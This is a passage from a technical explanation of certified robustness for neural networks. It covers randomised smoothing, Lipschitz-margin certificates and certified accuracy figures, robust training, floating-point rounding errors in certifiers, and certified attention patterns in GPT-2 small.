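Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including ones with no useful Lipschitz constant. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many copies of the input *x*, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every entry, and returns the class the network outputs most often.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the top class and the runner-up win a single vote, and let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within

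$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

of *x*. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz margin. The transformed probability $\Psi^{-1}(p_i)$ serves as the logit of class *i*, and moving the input by *r* changes it by at most *r*/σ, whatever the underlying network does. The formula is then the 2ε rule with ε = *r*/σ. If σ = 0.5, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

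Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the program uses a lower confidence limit estimated from votes. If all 1,000 votes go to one class, then with 99.9% confidence $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius rises to only 1.91, so a hundred times the computation increases it by about half.

The certificate can therefore be false, with a probability of at most 0.1% over the random noise that the program draws. When it is true, it covers every perturbation within the radius, including one chosen by an adversary. The calibrated thresholds described earlier are weaker in this respect, because their guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the calibration set. However, a smoothing certificate covers the majority vote, and the underlying network may give a different answer when it runs once without noise. Each certified prediction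 also takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

### Where the two kinds of certificate differ

| | Margin test for a surrogate | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The network: *f* replaces *g* | The input: *x′* replaces *x* |
| Inputs that one certificate covers | *x* alone | Every input within *r* of *x* |
| What sets the size of the disturbance | How much the surrogate leaves out, and how tight the proof is | The evaluator, who picks a radius |
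| True label | Plays no part | Plays no part in the certificate, but enters certified accuracy |
| Training to pass the test | Rare | Usual |

Published figures depend heavily on the choice of disturbance. Evaluators pick a radius that some networks can be expected to withstand, such as 0.141 for small colour photographs (36/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1). But an engineer who truncates or rounds a network has to accept whatever ε the proof gives, even one as large as Šíma and Vidnerová's ±85, which no evaluator would choose.

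The bound is also easier to prove for robustness certificates. The disturbances they allow form a ball, which is a simple shape, whereas the difference between *f* and *g* depends on every weight that changed.

### Certified accuracy

The standard figure for robustness is certified accuracy at radius *r*: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least *r*. Murray reports it separately from the certified rate, which ignores the label. His figures are for dense networks whose training aimed at robustness. They use Euclidean distance and the Lipschitz check for each pair of classes, and they assume exact arithmetic:

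| Task | Radius | Accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 89.10% | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 57.74% | 46.12% | 35.95% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07% | 86.17% | 75.37% |
| HIGGS particle collisions | 0.1 | 71.91% | 82.88% | 62.69% |

The HIGGS radius is in standardised units. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies four in ten unaltered images, so its certified accuracy is well below what stronger architectures can achieve.

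The best-known certification results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, come from randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by removing the added noise with an image generator before classification.

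Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of inputs that a network classifies both correctly and robustly. In Murray's CIFAR-10 experiment, attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the test images were not robust, and the Lipschitz check certified 46.1%. Neither method settled the remaining 20.5%. Researchers who rely on attacks alone get higher figures, but these are not guaranteed, because a stronger attack could lower them. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best result of this kind on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.

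### Why these are not coverage figures

On HIGGS the certified rate is 11 points higher than the accuracy, so many certified predictions must be wrong. The difference between the last two columns of the table shows that these errors make up 20.2% of the test set. Only the certified rate resembles coverage, because coverage would count these errors and certified accuracy excludes them.

Even the certified rate measures something else, because it depends on a radius and not on an error bound. For a given network the two are closely related. The margin test passes when $m_g > 2\varepsilon$, and the Lipschitz test passes when $m_g > \sqrt2 L r$. If these thresholds are equal, exactly the same inputs pass, so the coverage at ε equals the certified rate at

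$$r = \frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{L}.$$

The coverage curve and the plot of certified rate against radius are the same curve with different horizontal scales. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 0.2, as does ε = 0.1.

This suggests that a fair comparison would run both tests on the same inputs and the same network, so that the margins are the same. Either both tests should count the label or both should ignore it, and each threshold should come from a proof. Comparing a network trained for large margins with one trained only for accuracy would mostly measure the difference in training.

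Suppose an engineer truncates a 1-Lipschitz digit classifier and proves ε = 0.3. The margin test then requires a margin above 0.6, while robustness at radius 0.3 requires one above 0.42, so the robustness check certifies at least as many images on that classifier. This doesn't show which guarantee is more valuable, because there is no natural way to compare the size of a change to the pixels with the size of a change to the weights.

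### Training networks to pass

Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has small certified radii if its margins are small. Ordinary training doesn't widen the margins enough, but loss functions designed for robustness do. A common one subtracts $\sqrt2Lr$ from the correct class's logit before computing the usual loss, so the loss is low only if the correct class leads by more than the margin that radius *r* requires. Another, GloRo, adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose logit is the highest rival's logit plus $\sqrt2Lr$. An input is certified at radius *r* if the network doesn't choose the extra class.

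This works because the Lipschitz constant is fixed. Scaling up the logits can't increase the certified radius, because it raises *L* by the same factor as the margins. If *L* can't exceed 1, training can only widen a margin by moving the decision boundary further from the input. It can't do this for every image at once, so one recent loss function puts less weight on images whose margins are already larger than necessary, which lets training improve the others.

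Training for interval bound propagation instead raises certified accuracy by making the bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues show that the intervals are exact for a two-layer linear network only if the products summed in each entry of the combined weight matrix all have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. For a *d* × *d* matrix with no zero entries, this leaves only 2*d* − 1 of the *d*² signs free to vary. Training pushes networks towards this condition, which makes them easier to certify but also less accurate on unaltered images.

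More training data also raises certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points from adding generated images, and of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set.

Whether the same approach could raise coverage for surrogates depends on whether *f* can still change. If *f* is fixed and only *g* can be trained, widening *g*'s margins beyond *f*'s doesn't help. Because $m_g \le m_f + 2\varepsilon$, each unit by which *g*'s margin exceeds *f*'s requires at least one more unit of threshold. The only useful training target in that case is a smaller ε.

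If *f* is still in training, the loss could include a penalty of $\max(0,\, 2\varepsilon(x) - m_f(x))$, similar to the robust losses. This is practical for a bilinear layer because $\varepsilon(x)$ is the largest dropped eigenvalue times $\|x\|^2$, and training can reduce that eigenvalue directly. The margin penalty that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used on a language model widened small margins but did not reduce the rounding errors.

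The penalty would probably reduce accuracy. At the extreme, it removes every eigenvalue that the surrogate drops, so *f* and *g* become the same network. The certificate is then trivial, and the question is whether that simpler network is accurate enough. Training with the penalty also can't help a researcher who wants to understand an existing network.

Wider margins also help at run time, when an input image may already have been altered. If an alteration of size at most *r* changed the predicted class, the new class can't lead the old one by more than $\sqrt2Lr$. A program that rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2Lr$ will therefore reject every successful attack of that size, along with some unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues use this idea with estimated Lipschitz constants, so they can prove only some of their rejections. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one version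 of their detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images at a radius of 0.5. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

### Combining the two certificates

An engineer who runs a surrogate on inputs from the outside world may want both guarantees at once: that *f* agrees with *g*, and that *f*'s answer would survive a small change to the input. Suppose that every logit of *g* is within ε of *f*'s throughout the ball of radius *r* around *x*, and that *g* has Lipschitz constant *L*. For any *x′* in the ball and any rival *j*,

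$$f_a(x') - f_j(x') \;\ge\; g_a(x') - g_j(x') - 2\varepsilon \;\ge\; m_g(x) - \sqrt2\,L r - 2\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality is line 3 of the margin theorem's proof, applied at *x′*. The second is the Lipschitz step for *g*. It follows that *f* predicts *a* everywhere in the ball if

$$m_g(x) > 2\varepsilon + \sqrt2\,L r.$$

Solving for *r* shows that the error bound reduces the radius by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/L$. With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the reduction is about 0.14, so the radius in the running example falls from 1.27 to 1.13. It falls to 0.42 with ε = 0.6 and to zero with ε = 0.9. A smaller Lipschitz constant makes the reduction larger for the same ε, but it also makes the radius before the reduction larger for the same margin.

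The derivation doesn't use a Lipschitz constant for *f*, which helps because *f* may be a large network without a useful one. If *f* does have a known constant, the steps can be reversed. The margin theorem first gives a lower bound on *f*'s margin at *x*, and the Lipschitz step then extends the result to nearby inputs. The threshold is the same, with *f*'s constant as *L*, but the error bound ε only has to hold at *x*, which is usually easier to prove than a bound over a whole ball.

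Bilinear surrogates need a small adjustment, because a quadratic function has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Let *D* be the difference between the surrogate's matrices for classes *a* and *j*. If the input moves by δ, of length at most *r*, then *a*'s lead over *j* becomes

$$x^\top D x + 2\,(Dx)\cdot\delta + \delta^\top D\,\delta \;\ge\; x^\top D x - 2\,\|Dx\|\,r - \rho\,r^2,$$

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of *D* in absolute value. The dropped terms can reduce the lead in *f* by a further $\kappa_{aj}(\|x\| + r)^2$, the pairwise bound from earlier at the longest input in the ball.

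In the earlier example $\|x\|^2$ was 2, A led B by 1.8, and $\kappa_{AB}$ was 0.75. Suppose also that $\|Dx\| = 1.3$ and ρ = 1. Considering only A and B, the surrogate's answer is safe up to a radius of 0.57. For *f* the radius is only 0.06, because the allowance for truncation error at $x$ is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, which leaves 0.3 of the lead for perturbations.

### Certificates for floating-point networks

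Most robustness proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers round, both when running the network and when calculating the certificate. Power iteration, for instance, can underestimate the largest singular value, and an *L* that is too small gives a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in GloRo's reference code. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than the code had left uncertified.

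Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the true value from above. It multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the singular values, and repeats this *n* times. Taking *n* square roots of the result's Frobenius norm gives an upper bound on the original matrix's largest singular value. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bound is 2.24 before any iteration, 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two. Murray runs this in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven allowance for rounding. Exact arithmetic took tens of hours for the input layer of his CIFAR-10 network, while his whole calculation for that network takes under 20 seconds.

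Rounding inside the network is harder to handle. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can round in different directions and give outputs that differ by a fixed amount. Murray tested whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to cover this error. He took a certifier that he and two colleagues had formally verified for real arithmetic and searched for pairs of inputs that refuted its certificates when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. He stopped after finding 30 pairs for each of three image classifiers, at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the standard radii, he found no refuted certificate for any test image.

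The result changed when Murray let an adversary choose the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants don't change. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, he found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same method refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

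His remedy has the form of the combined certificate. The network that rounds plays the part of *f*, and the ideal network that computes with real numbers plays the part of *g*. Since nobody can run the ideal network, the margin that the check uses is *f*'s own, and the argument has to cross between the networks twice:

1. At *x*, the ideal network's lead over rival *j* is at least the observed lead minus a rounding bound $E_{\text{centre}}$.
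2. When the input moves by at most *r*, the ideal network's lead falls by at most $L_{aj}\,r$.
3. At *x′*, the rounded network's lead is at least the ideal one minus a second bound, $E_{\text{ball}}$, which holds throughout the ball.

The certificate therefore requires the observed lead to exceed $L_{aj}\,r + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}$ for every rival. If an engineer can run the surrogate, the certificate needs only the second crossing, so 2ε appears once in the combined certificate. Rounding also limits how tight the pairwise bounds can be, because the computer rounds the two logits separately and their errors don't cancel even when the two rows of output weights are nearly equal.

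The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and for most tasks it lowered the certified rate only slightly. The rate fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 82.88% to 76.76% on HIGGS. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, because rounding errors grow with the length of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST characters. The size of the network doesn't explain the drop, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 points.

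Before deployment, an engineer can recover some of the lost certifications by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit outputs at *x*, plus the tiny proven error of the 64-bit run, replaces the worst-case bound at the centre of the ball. Measured sizes of the hidden values tighten the bound for the rest of the ball. Together, these changes raised the certified rate on CIFAR-10 to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified nothing on any task.

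Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but his certifier is a separate Python program, which he tested and audited but did not prove correct. His rounding bounds could also be added to the margin test for a surrogate, and would matter most when the surrogate differs only slightly from *f*.

### Certified attention patterns

Explanations of how a transformer works often rely on where its attention goes. For example, a researcher might claim that one attention head attends to an earlier copy of the current word. Researchers usually base such claims on particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove some of them for every point in a small neighbourhood of an input.

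Since softmax preserves the ranking of a head's attention scores, the most attended token stays the same as long as its score stays the highest. This is the margin argument with tokens in place of classes. In the first layer, the score is a quadratic function of the token vectors, apart from the effect of a normalisation step in some models. A challenger's score minus the leader's is then

$$c + \sum_k b_k \alpha_k + \sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\,\alpha_k\alpha_l,$$

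where each $\alpha_k$ lies between −1 and 1 and says how far one entry of the input has moved within its allowed range. The constant *c* is negative, since the leader is ahead at the original input. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives an upper limit,

$$c + \sum_k |b_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2\,|H_{kl}|.$$

If this limit is negative for every challenger, the head attends most to the same token throughout the neighbourhood. For example, suppose *c* = −1, *b* = (0.4, 0.2), the diagonal entries are 0.1 and −0.3, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.05. The limit is −1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the challenger never gets as much attention as the top token. The diagonal entry of −0.3 adds nothing to the limit because a square is never negative.

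They applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as attending to a previous copy of the same token. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, head 0.10 attended as expected on all 60 and head 0.1 on 36. When every entry of the token vectors could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified head 0.10 on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on only one. At 0.001 the figures were 95% and zero, and at 0.002 both were zero. Researchers had put the two heads in the same category by inspecting single inputs, but head 0.10's attention withstands small changes much better than head 0.1's.

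These neighbourhoods allow changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so they contain no other text. A certificate of this kind can't show that a head behaves the same way on a reworded sentence. For a small model, BERT-tiny, regions containing five paraphrases of a sentence distinguished two heads that the small neighbourhoods could not.

The results are weaker beyond the first layer. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the approximation's error. A proven bound exists, but the reported experiments instead multiply an estimate from samples by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The certificates therefore hold only if the scaled estimate is large enough, as with any measured ε. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and neighbourhood size found no counterexample. In GPT-2 small's second layer, the method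 certified 47.9% of the attention patterns, while attacks failed to change 78.1%.

GPT-2 small's next-token predictions passed on 90% of 50 test inputs when the comparison covered only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Including the remaining 50,237 tokens cut this to 40%, because they required a crude Lipschitz bound.

A stable attention pattern is not necessarily an important one. A synthetic transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads could do without the head with the more stable pattern, because the task required attention to move with the input. Over 20 training runs, removing one head from each model left an average accuracy under attack of 84.5% when the head was chosen by certified stability, compared with 78.5% when it was chosen by the size of its gradients.
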